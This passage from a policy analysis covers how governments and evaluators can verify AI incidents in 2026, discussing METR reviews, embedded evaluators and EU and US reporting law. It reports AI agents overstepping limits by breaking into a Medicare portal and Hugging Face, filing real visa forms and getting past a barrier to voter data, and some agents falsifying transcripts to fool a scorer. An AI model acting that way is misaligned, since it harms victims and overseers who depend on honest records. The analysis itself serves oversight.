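Anthropic's terms also varied between reviews. It could have vetoed the assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, though it made no redactions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so and explain whether the findings depended on the missing information.

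That November review suggests that a company can have the right to redact without suppressing unwelcome findings. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. The redactions mainly affected readers who wanted to check the work. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that heavy redaction made METR's findings on the speed of the company's research harder to check. He argued that the missing details could have helped other companies move faster.

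A verifier of emergencies would need at least the right to say what kind of information is missing and how much it matters. For example, the finding "We found no sign that the agents are still active" is much weaker evidence if the developer has withheld all the logs from the last few days.

### METR's plan for root-cause investigations

A week after OpenAI admitted responsibility, METR proposed a regular procedure for such cases. According to The Decoder, companies would keep systematic records of incidents in which agents acted against their developers' or users' intentions. Independent researchers would lead, or at least review, a deeper investigation of the most serious ones. METR had already documented 44 such incidents at several companies in a May report.

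An investigation would first establish which models were involved, how they reasoned and whether they deceived anyone. To look for the cause in training, researchers would then rerun the models in similar situations and search the training data for earlier examples of the same behaviour. They might also retrain a model without some of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. Finally, they would assess whether the developer's planned remedies would work.

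METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it also suggests narrower early investigations to establish the basic facts. The Hugging Face investigation was one of these. For a verifier, the early investigation matters most, because a parliament voting on emergency powers in the first week needs to know which model was responsible and whether it has stopped. The full investigation becomes important later, when a government must decide whether to let the developer use the model again.

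METR is investigating cases in which Anthropic's Claude models got out of test environments and into the systems of real organizations, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this inquiry is separate from METR's November report on Anthropic's research. METR also asked to analyse incidents inside OpenAI, but OpenAI agreed in November to narrower work.

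### Embedded evaluators

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside the company with about the same access as employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Evaluators who already worked inside the company, had access to its systems and knew its records could have started on the Hugging Face case nine days earlier, on 20 July. They might also have noticed the message board in May.

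Anthropic's first choice was the consulting company Accenture. Tom's Guide points out that the two already ran a joint business group and that Anthropic would pay for the work directly. A group of evaluators objected in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. The objection is strong because Accenture would have a lot to lose if it fell out with Anthropic.

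METR's arrangement with Anthropic, which Anthropic announced on 15 October, is more promising. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish findings on risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval. Anthropic can redact only certain material, such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how its models are built. These terms would remove several of the problems the investigators had at OpenAI, although Anthropic offered the access voluntarily.

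OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations on 16 November. Apollo Research will place a team of six at OpenAI for four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Transluce will examine the company's alignment tests for six weeks, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

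thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the access falls well short of Altman's promise. They cannot read the company's internal messages, they can speak only to certain employees, and none of them has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments. The three dismissed researchers also consider it a retreat. OpenAI calls this a first phase and says that more will follow.

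Some of the details would help a verifier. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but it can't ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learned from an employee only if OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can tell readers that it refused. This is a reasonable way to handle interviews, though it lets OpenAI find out early what its staff have been saying.

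Transluce's terms would seriously limit it after an incident, because it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. An internal model ran about 95 percent of the agents in the Hugging Face attack, so under that rule the public would have learned only about the other 5 percent. The four assignments, as OpenAI has described them, also do not include investigating new incidents. If its agents attacked another company, OpenAI would again have to decide whether to let outsiders investigate and what they could ask.

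## Incidents whose victims did not hold the evidence: Medicare, a German wiki and US visa forms

Hugging Face noticed the July attack itself, and its logs contained the name of OpenAI's package server. Other organizations affected by AI agents in 2026 had less evidence. An OpenAI agent broke into a website belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the agency in charge found out nearly 12 weeks later, when OpenAI emailed it. Volunteer researchers had to work out who had taken over a disused German wiki. US officials heard from Anthropic that one of its models had been filing visa applications.

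### The Medicare portal

OpenAI asked an agent, running without the safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June in Australia (18 June in the United States), the agent failed to get non-public data from one government health agency and then broke into a portal that publishes Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

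OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of agent runs. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message about 36 hours later. OpenAI wrote that the model had made the server carry out instructions without a password. The model had read parts of internal program files and settings, created a small test file and read it back. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model reached patient records.

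Services Australia could check some of this. By 15 September its penetration testers, who attack systems with permission to find weaknesses, had helped confirm the flaw, and the agency took the portal offline. But the confirmation showed only that someone could have broken in. Staff had to search their logs to find out what the agent had done, and on 18 September they were still checking whether it had gone beyond what OpenAI described. That day a briefing told the minister there was "currently no evidence" of access to patient records. The wording was close to OpenAI's own, and the agency had not finished the check needed to support it.

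Even a complete search of the Australian logs would probably not have shown which model sent the commands, what its instructions were or whether it saved copies elsewhere. On 16 September the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, asked OpenAI's Australian staff for more context. The next day it helped arrange a 22 September call with OpenAI's security team in San Francisco.

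Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach only on 19 September, because Services Australia had been handling it as an ordinary cyber incident. Services Australia's security chief planned to ask OpenAI not to publish anything unless both sides agreed. The prime minister revealed the breach on 24 September.

### What the Australian inquiries have obtained

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologized to a parliamentary committee in Sydney on 6 October. He agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. He said OpenAI had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. The company had confirmed that its agents got data, some of it non-public, from at least five Australian government websites. Kwon knew of no further Australian cases.

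The committee could not easily check that last answer, because doing so would have required searching OpenAI's transcripts or the logs of every Australian organization with a website. OpenAI was using about 7,000 dedicated chips to review roughly 50 petabytes of data, and it had notified more than 100 organizations worldwide.

The most detailed evidence so far is nearly 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released on 23 November at a senator's request. They show how officials responded but contain little about the agent beyond what OpenAI had told them. No Australian body appears to have announced that it has the agent's transcript. The government set up a task force and ordered a rapid review, and in October it was still considering whether the breach had broken Australian law.

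Notification has become faster. According to KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon said OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, which let it warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. The state still depended on OpenAI to notice the hack.

### Tracing the German wiki from outside

DSE wiki is a 25-year-old German-language site for programmers. People had edited it only 20 times in the previous decade, but from late May 2026 AI agents made about 17,000 edits to it. Two researchers, Sydney Von Arx and Cormac Slade Byrd, found the activity in late August while looking for signs of unauthorized agents. They could investigate because the wiki's edit history and server logs were, unusually, public.

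The agents seemed to be taking a timed research test, usually with five questions. One agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question and as little as 65 seconds for later ones. Many agents got questions that others had already answered, so they used the wiki to share answers.

In collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, the researchers attributed the agents to OpenAI. Their argument can be broken into four steps:

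1. **AI agents wrote the posts.** More than 3,700 different usernames appeared within six weeks, and their messages discussed the test questions and the limits on their own internet access.
2. **The agents used OpenAI's models.** Many usernames mentioned OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". About 98.5 percent of the edits came from Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI uses. Within minutes of an edit, the same page usually received a request from an address that OpenAI lists as part of ChatGPT's tool for reading web pages.
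3. **OpenAI ran them, not a customer.** The researchers could not find the test questions in any public test. An outsider would have had to pay for thousands of agents, and OpenAI's public safeguards would probably have blocked some of what they tried.
4. **OpenAI's staff found out.** On 21 June people began viewing the pages from 13 internet addresses registered to OpenAI. The agents stopped the next day, apart from a few edits in early July.

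The three pieces of evidence for the second step are less independent than they look, because a large customer running agents on OpenAI's models could have left all of them. Anyone can choose a username or rent a machine from Azure, and any user can ask ChatGPT to read a page.

The third step therefore has to rule out that a customer ran the agents, and it relies on what the researchers could not find and what an outsider would probably not pay for. The staff visits are strong evidence that OpenAI knew about the activity, but weaker evidence that it ran the agents, because staff who caught a customer misusing a model might also have looked at the wiki and then suspended the account. In an emergency, a government might need to suspend one customer if a customer was responsible, or stop a frontier developer's internal testing if the developer was.

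The researchers also lacked the agents' written reasoning and could not recover some deleted pages. They could not tell whether the agents were being trained or tested.

OpenAI initially said it could not respond to a report it had not seen. On 5 September, the day after publication, it described the incident as one "where our agents wrote to several internet sites", in a statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. That confirmed the researchers' main conclusion, though OpenAI disputed that the activity was a hack, according to Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco*. The statement did not identify the model or its instructions. OpenAI also did not say when it had learned of the activity, according to Fortune (2026). The company had considered the activity similar to misbehaviour it had already reported.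 OpenAI had signed an EU code that sets reporting deadlines, but not for this kind of event, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

Once OpenAI had confirmed its role, investigators could use the wiki to identify the same agents elsewhere. They looked for identical strings of text, similar usernames and the same obscure questions, such as one about cancer rates in Iowa. Those who spoke to Reuters agreed that the agents had used more than ten other sites, but their counts differed and Reuters could not verify each one. A matching string is good evidence if the other site recorded it before September, but after that anyone could have copied it from the published data.

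The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, could search its own records. On 5 October it reported unapproved edits, failed attempts to exploit a note-taking tool and heavy traffic that "may have contributed" to a partial outage in May. But it said only that it "believes" OpenAI operated the agents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026).

### The visa forms

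In July 2026, Anthropic began reviewing transcripts of its own tests for cases where its Claude models had reached real websites. On 9 October it reported that a model could not open a practice copy of a government form, so it found the real website and submitted the form there. The model was an unreleased research model, according to @IT's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026).

Anthropic did not publicly name the agency. The State Department separately confirmed that an Anthropic test model had submitted 20 visa applications, none of which the department processed. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) treats the two accounts as describing the same event, which seems right.

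Published accounts disagree about when the AI submitted the visa applications. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates 19 of them to August 2025 and the other to May 2026. HuffPost's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* (2026) puts all 20 in 2026. Depending on which account is right, most of the applications went unreported for either two months or 14. The department could presumably settle this in minutes by checking the dates on the applications.

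But the department could not have learned much about the cause from the applications alone. An incomplete form might come from a person who gave up or from a simple spam program. An investigator would need Anthropic's transcript to learn that the practice form had failed and that nobody had told the model to use the real one.

That distinction matters under new guidance that three US federal agencies published in October. The guidance defines a "super intelligence control incident", which covers an agent that, without being told to, does something serious enough to undermine the limits or oversight its operator set. Hoefer explains that the definition excludes cases caused mainly by an adversary directing the agent. A verifier with only the victim's logs could not apply the definition, because it depends on what the agent had been told to do. The guidance also asks developers to preserve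 evidence and keep logs that are hard to alter, but it is voluntary.

Anthropic had little reason to invent this incident, as with the one in its GTG-1002 report. It is harder to know what the company missed or decided not to report. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI has acknowledged some incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after others published them.

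The government also relied on Anthropic to say whether the danger was over. In a statement quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, the White House said Anthropic had told it that the activity had stopped. Anthropic said it was cutting off internet access in all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring worked. An inspector could have checked that, but the White House statement did not mention an inspection.

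Victims may also keep quiet. Anthropic said it had left out the names of affected organizations because some had asked it to. It also told Georgia's secretary of state that Claude had got around a barrier to the state's vote-count data. The New Republic's *Claude Spontaneously Accesses Key Swing State's Voter Data* reports that the state did not disclose this for three weeks, although federal officials urged it to do so.

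### Matching the two sets of records

The victim's records are usually the best evidence of what was done, but usually only the developer's records show which model did it and on whose instructions. In the Medicare case, OpenAI said its agent had created a test file on the server. If Services Australia's logs show that file appearing in the same minute as in OpenAI's transcript, the two records support each other. If the logs also show a second file that OpenAI never mentioned, either OpenAI's account is incomplete or another intruder used the same flaw.

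Collecting the two accounts separately would be better. Services Australia already had OpenAI's description when it searched its logs, so its staff might have paid less attention to anything the description left out. A verifier could give one team the logs but not OpenAI's email, and ask the team to list everything unusual from that morning.

Some events will appear in neither set. A victim's logs may be overwritten before the developer admits the incident. The Medicare notification came 83 days after the breach, so a server that kept its logs for 60 days would have had none from the breach left to compare.

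### When the logs are in another country

An Australian verifier could order Services Australia to hand over its logs, but an Australian order has no automatic force in California. The established legal routes for getting evidence from abroad were designed for criminal investigations, so a verifier without a criminal case probably could not use them. Under a mutual legal assistance treaty, one government asks another to obtain evidence, which often takes months. Australia and the United States also have a faster agreement, in force since 2024, that lets Australian agencies send orders directly to American communications companies in serious criminal cases. Those orders cannot target American citizens or companies, so they probably would not reach OpenAI's records of its own tests.

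Parliaments have a similar problem with witnesses. An Australian Senate inquiry asked OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei in writing to appear, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs called to appear at Australian AI probe* (2026). The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that Altman declined to appear at the 6 October hearing. Kwon flew in instead, probably because OpenAI wanted to repair relations with the Australian government.

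A verifier in this position can still secure the local logs before they expire. It can then ask the developer a narrow question, such as whether any of its systems contacted a certain server between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June. A company can answer that much faster than a request for all its transcripts, and a false denial would be risky because another victim's logs or a former employee might expose it. The verifier can also ask on the first day for a cryptographic hash of the relevant transcripts. This is a short code computed from the files that changes if anybody edits them, so it would reveal later tampering, though it would not prove that the transcripts were complete.

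New laws could give the verifier more leverage. Australia plans AI safety legislation for 2027 and is considering mandatory incident reporting, which OpenAI says it would welcome. But reporting alone would give Australia only the company's version of events. A stronger law would require any company selling AI services in the country to let the verifier inspect its records of any incident there, even if it keeps them abroad. A company might refuse and leave, but few would want to give up a market that size to avoid sharing one set of transcripts.

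The other option is to work with a body in the developer's country that has the power to collect the records. This could be quick if the two governments trust each other. OpenAI is already working on ways to report incidents to the US government, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*. But Australia would depend on the US government to pass on the evidence, and that government might want to protect an American company or might itself be making the claim that needs checking. If the transcripts never arrive, the verifier should publish a narrower finding that somebody ran commands on the Medicare server on 19 June, that OpenAI says it was one of its agents, and that the verifier has not seen the records that would confirm it.

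## Laws that compel disclosure in the EU and US states

Australian officials had no obvious way to make OpenAI hand over the transcript of the Medicare break-in. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can demand records from AI developers and fine those that refuse. US state laws mostly require a company to report an incident in a few sentences. In both places, reporting deadlines generally run from when the developer discovers what its model did, so a developer that notices late can report late without breaking any rule.

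### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act covers companies that offer general-purpose AI models in the EU, wherever they are based. The Commission enforces this part of the Act through its AI Office and has been able to use its investigative powers since 2 August 2026, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The first of those powers, described on the European Commission's *Article 91* page, lets the Commission demand the documents the Act requires developers to keep and any other information it needs to assess their compliance. The Commission sets the deadline, and the article specifies no minimum or maximum. A company's lawyers may answer for it, but the company remains responsible if the answer is wrong or incomplete.

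The second power is access to the model. Under *Article 92*, as published on the European Commission's website, the AI Office can evaluate a model when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or to investigate a systemic risk (roughly, a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models). It must first consult the AI Board, which is made up of representatives of the member states.

A scientific panel of independent experts can ask the Commission to demand information that the panel needs for its work, and it can issue an alert that gives the AI Office a reason to evaluate a model. This could be useful in an emergency, because the panel might raise a question that neither the developer nor a minister wanted to ask. The Commission still decides whether to act on the panel's requests and alerts.

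Neither power exists to establish whether a particular event happened. In the hypothetical blackout, the Commission could probably get Model X's transcripts by asking whether the developer had met its duty to track serious incidents. But the articles apply only to the model's provider, so they would not let the Commission demand the electricity company's login records, which cleared Model X. A national authority would have to get those.

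### Weights, source code and logs

The European Commission set out its detailed procedures in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* page. The Commission can ask for access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that hosts the model, for the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs, and for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. This is much more access than OpenAI gave METR and Redwood, who could neither search the company's systems nor run the internal model behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

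The procedures do not mention logs of past runs or compute records. Employee-level access would probably include both, but a company could argue that an evaluation covers what a model can do, not the records of one night in July. The Commission would do better to demand the records under Article 91 and the model under Article 92. The powers are only months old, so the EU's courts have had little chance to rule on that argument.

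The Act is harder to apply to internal models because it covers models that a company places on the EU market. OpenAI never meant to release the main model in the attack. If an internal model is a version of a released one, there is a decent argument that the Commission has authority over it, because the EU's voluntary code for developers counts versions with few or no safeguards as part of the same model. The Act might not cover a separate model that never leaves the company.

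One clause lets the Commission make a developer switch off any logging that would record what the Commission's evaluators do. This stops the developer from learning what the evaluators are looking for, but it also removes an outside record of how they handled the evidence. If a developer later claimed that evaluators had altered a file, the Commission would need its own log to prove otherwise.

### Appointing outside experts

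The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out an evaluation. It can choose members of the scientific panel directly, or draw up a list in advance and pick from it without a new selection procedure. Either route might take days, whereas a public tender could take months. The developer can object in writing to an expert but cannot veto the appointment.

When judging an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership, management, staff or resources, and any contracts the expert has had with that developer or any other over at least the previous 12 months. Accenture would do badly on this test because it has a joint business group with Anthropic. METR and Apollo Research might too, because both signed agreements with OpenAI in November. The rule requires the Commission to weigh such contracts rather than exclude everyone who has one. This seems sensible because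 the people who know a developer's systems best have usually worked with a developer.

The test also covers experts' independence from AI companies but barely addresses their independence from governments. Almost the only requirement on this point is that the Commission consider whether it has appointed the expert before. In one respect this matters less than it would for the US federal government, because the claim of an emergency would normally come from a national government, and the Commission is not part of one. But the Commission can also restrict models itself, and if it did, experts it had appointed would be checking its case for doing so.

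### What happens when a company refuses

A developer that withholds information or access, or supplies misleading information, faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101* page. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, which should be enough to make most companies answer eventually.

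The threat of a fine will not make a company answer within a week, because the Commission must first send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The company can also ask to see the Commission's file. Articles 91 to 93 of the AI Act do not let the Commission enter a developer's offices and copy its servers, although it has long been able to inspect premises in competition cases.

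The Commission can act against a model faster than it can obtain records about it. It can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, and can fine the developer for not complying. In urgent cases, it can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. An interim order requires a risk of serious damage and a prima facie finding, based on a first look at the evidence, that the developer broke the Act.

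That second condition is odd for an emergency, because a developer might follow every rule and still lose control of a model. The Commission would then face a real danger without an infringement. It might also be tempted to find an infringement quickly. In either case, a verifier's report on what happened would be useful before the order, though the rules do not require one.

### The first requests

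The Commission sent its first information requests in August 2026. Borak (2026) reported in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received them. The requests followed hacking incidents that involved models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. A spokesman said the requests covered safety, security and how the companies train their models.

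The Commission did not name the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, confirmed the requests in an interview. She said the Commission had not sent them to every provider because it had already been in close contact with some. According to the Commission, the AI Office had been receiving information from developers and holding technical meetings with them since the previous year.

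Officials described the requests as questions about general practices. A reply might explain how a company isolates its test environments without including any transcript from July. The requests show that the Commission is willing to use its new powers, but they are weak evidence that it could investigate a live incident, which would mean asking one company for specific records and reading them within days. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) doubt that the institutions are ready for this. They argue that the Act relies on intermittent monitoring, that agents need more technical expertise than governments can easily pay for, and that splitting enforcement between national authorities and the AI Office could delay intervention. The maintenance agent in the blackout is an example of the split, because a developer supplied the model but the electricity company built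 the agent.

### Reporting a serious incident in the EU

Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents without being asked. Article 55 of the Act requires them to do so "without undue delay". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) (GPAI stands for general-purpose AI) turns that phrase into deadlines, which run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved:

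| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

A developer must report if it suspects the link with reasonable likelihood, even without proof. The code is voluntary, though most of the relevant companies have signed it. A company that hasn't signed must still report without undue delay, but it could dispute what counts as undue. The code allows signatories to miss a deadline in exceptional circumstances.

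The first report must cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the model involved and what the developer has done about it. It must also describe the material that shows the model's role. This description is much less useful to a verifier than the evidence itself, but the AI Office can use it to identify specific records, such as a set of 1,200 transcripts, that the Commission can then demand. The root-cause analysis can come later, in updates due at least every four weeks or in a final report within 60 days of the developer resolving the incident. The Commission published a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

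### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which go up to $1 million per violation and apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

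The list covers four kinds of incident. The first is harm from a catastrophic risk, with the same threshold as in the FRONTIER Act. The second and third are loss of control of a model and unauthorized access to its weights, both of which count only if somebody is killed or hurt. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

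The Hugging Face attack probably would not qualify. Nobody was hurt, so only the last category could apply. Some agents falsified their own transcripts, but they were trying to fool an automated scorer, and it is debatable whether a scorer counts as monitoring. The EU code would have treated the attack as a serious cybersecurity breach and required a report within five days.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law more closely. Developers must report an incident to a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that it occurred, a shorter deadline than California's. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The FRONTIER Act would override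 the New York and California laws, as well as Illinois's SB 315.

### Do the state laws produce evidence?

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI think American reporting requirements "are insufficient". In a September 2026 article for The Guardian, summarized in Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, they pointed out that the only outsiders who had examined the Hugging Face incident did so with OpenAI's consent. They wrote that no government agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate. They propose a federal body that could compel documents and testimony, modelled on the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates plane crashes.

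Under California's SB 53, an incident report needs to contain only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the company was using the model internally. A sentence such as "On 11 July our agents broke into another company's servers" would meet most of these requirements. The law does not give the Office of Emergency Services the right to see a transcript, nor does it provide the office with inspectors.

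The criticism is less convincing when applied to all government powers. California's attorney general can issue investigative subpoenas under older state laws and has already sued OpenAI over its agents. That office has legal authority but presumably few staff who can read a million-token transcript, while CAISI, the federal testing centre, has such staff but cannot compel anything. The EU, by contrast, has tried to combine legal authority and technical expertise in one institution, which can bring in outside experts where its own staff fall short.

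Arnold and Llerena would allow their proposed body to investigate only when clearly defined triggers are met, and to examine only the incident in question. These limits would reassure companies, but if the trigger were as narrow as California's, the body would not have investigated in July.

Employees are another source of evidence, and both systems protect them to some extent. SB 53 bars retaliation against staff responsible for handling safety risks who report a catastrophic danger to the attorney general or federal authorities. The EU code lists not retaliating against people who inform the authorities as one sign of a healthy company culture. It is much less clear that either would help an employee who spoke frankly to an outside evaluator such as METR. Two of the researchers dismissed by OpenAI believe they lost their jobs for doing so.

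### One incident over 30 days

Suppose that in February 2027 a Californian developer is running an agent on the public version of Model X. During a research task, the agent breaks into a Belgian electricity company and switches off several substations. Power returns by morning, but a man has broken his leg on a dark staircase. A minister immediately announces that a rogue AI is responsible. The developer finds the agent's transcript on day 4.

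Belgian cyber officials learn of the break-in first, because the EU's NIS2 directive on network security requires the electricity company to send them an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. The officials can look at the company's logs in the first few days, but the logs may show only that somebody typed commands from a rented server.

| Authority | Must learn of Model X's role by | First sees a developer's log |
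|---|---|---|
| New York's Department of Financial Services | Day 7 | No date set |
| EU AI Office | Day 9 | About day 18, if it asks on day 10 and allows a week |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Day 19 | No date set |

The EU deadline depends on whether the blackout counts as an irreversible disruption. If it does, the developer must report to the AI Office by day 6. Because power was restored, the developer can reasonably use the five-day deadline for a cybersecurity breach instead. Without the man's broken leg, the incident might not have qualified for reporting in either US state. If the agent still had access to the substations on day 4, however, California's 24-hour rule could apply, and the developer would have to notify an appropriate authority by day 5.

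Day 18 is an optimistic guess because it assumes that the Commission would decide within a day which records it wanted and that the developer would hand them over on time. If the developer refused, the Commission could not require a reply to its preliminary findings before day 41, even if it sent them on day 20. A developer that cooperated fully would still not owe its first four-week update, with whatever root-cause analysis it had by then, until day 37.

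If the Belgian government restricted Model X on the first night, its seven-day emergency order would lapse two days before the AI Office had to receive any report. The dates above all assume that the developer needed only four days to find the transcript. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to record the Medicare breach, and if this developer were as slow, the 30 days would end without a report from it.

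### A proposal for notice within 24 hours

*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025) would have a government agency learn of incidents much sooner and give it a right to investigate. This academic proposal borrows from American rules for nuclear power, aviation and dangerous biological research. A developer would report an incident to the agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could coordinate containment, then investigate the cause with extensive black-box access, some white-box access and the relevant documents. Afterwards it could order all relevant developers to improve their security.

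In the Belgian case, the agency would hear on day 5, four days before the AI Office. The difference would have been larger in the Medicare case, where OpenAI waited about four weeks after recording the breach to tell Services Australia.

Ortega's definition of an incident may be more valuable than the deadline. Before releasing a model, a developer would write a "national security case", a structured argument that the model does not pose certain dangers. Any event that weakened a claim in the case would be an incident. If the developer had claimed that Model X could not break into industrial networks unaided, the Belgian break-in would qualify whether or not anyone was injured, and so would a near miss. The drawback is that the developer writes the claims and could make them vague enough to be hard to contradict, so the agency would need the power to reject a vague case.

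The proposal also focuses on models that the public can already use. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too, but the current plan would not have covered the unreleased model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The proposal's access powers mainly cover the system, so to find out what Model X did in Belgium, the agency would have to insist that "relevant documentation" includes transcripts and logs.

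A notice due within 24 hours will often be wrong, because the developer will not have had time to check the facts. The agency would also get many reports of minor events. Both problems seem acceptable if the first notice can be a few lines long and nobody treats it as a finding.

### Legal obstacles to faster access

A legislature that wanted to require logs on day 1 would face obstacles in several older bodies of law, though most are smaller than companies may suggest.

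Trade secret rules limit what an authority can publish more than what it can demand. Under the European Commission's procedures, a company may have to justify each claim of secrecy, and if it fails to do so, the Commission can treat the information as non-confidential. If the Commission wants to disclose something that the company still calls secret, the company has a week to object. If the Commission then decides against the company, it must wait at least another week before disclosure. A verifier that had to report within seven days could not wait that long, so it would have to write findings that made sense without the disputed details. American law also protects trade secrets given to the government. In a 1984 case about pesticide data, the Supreme Court held that a government that promises confidentiality and then discloses a trade secret may have to pay compensation.

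**Searches.** The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars unreasonable searches, sets a lower bar for demanding documents than for entering premises. American courts usually uphold an agency's subpoena if the agency has authority over the subject and asks for relevant records in reasonably specific terms. But in a 2015 case about hotel guest registers, the Supreme Court held that a business must normally be able to get a neutral review before it is punished for refusing. A verifier would therefore want a judge on call, so that the review could be finished within hours. Entering a data centre without consent normally requires a warrant, except in a true emergency or a closely regulated industry. The Court has recognized only a handful of such industries, including mining and gun sales, and it is not obvious that AI development would qualify.

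The federal Stored Communications Act generally requires the government to get a warrant for the contents of messages that a service holds for its users. It is unsettled how far this covers customers' conversations with an AI model. The law lets a company disclose the contents voluntarily if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. A developer's own test runs, like those that reached Hugging Face, contain no customer messages.

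**Privilege.** A company can normally keep its confidential communications with its lawyers from investigators, but not the underlying facts. A lawyer's email assessing the Belgian incident may be privileged, but the transcript of the agent's run is not. Companies sometimes commission forensic reports through their lawyers to try to protect those too, but this does not always work. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give people suing it a report on its data breach, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without any lawsuit. A verifier can avoid most disputes over privilege by asking for raw logs and writing its own report.

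The law is weakest on preserving evidence, the part that matters most in the first hours after an incident. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that the relevant information is often scattered and easily overwritten by the time a developer learns of an incident. The EU code requires signatories to keep what they gather about an incident for at least five years, but they cannot gather logs that a server has already deleted. According to the law firm Freshfields, another article of the AI Act says a company must tell the authorities before it alters an AI system in ways that could affect later analysis of the cause. This duty covers high-risk systems, such as those used in critical infrastructure, and would not bind the developer of a general-purpose model as such. The EU has postponed the rules for high-risk systems until at least 2 December 2027, according to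 the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

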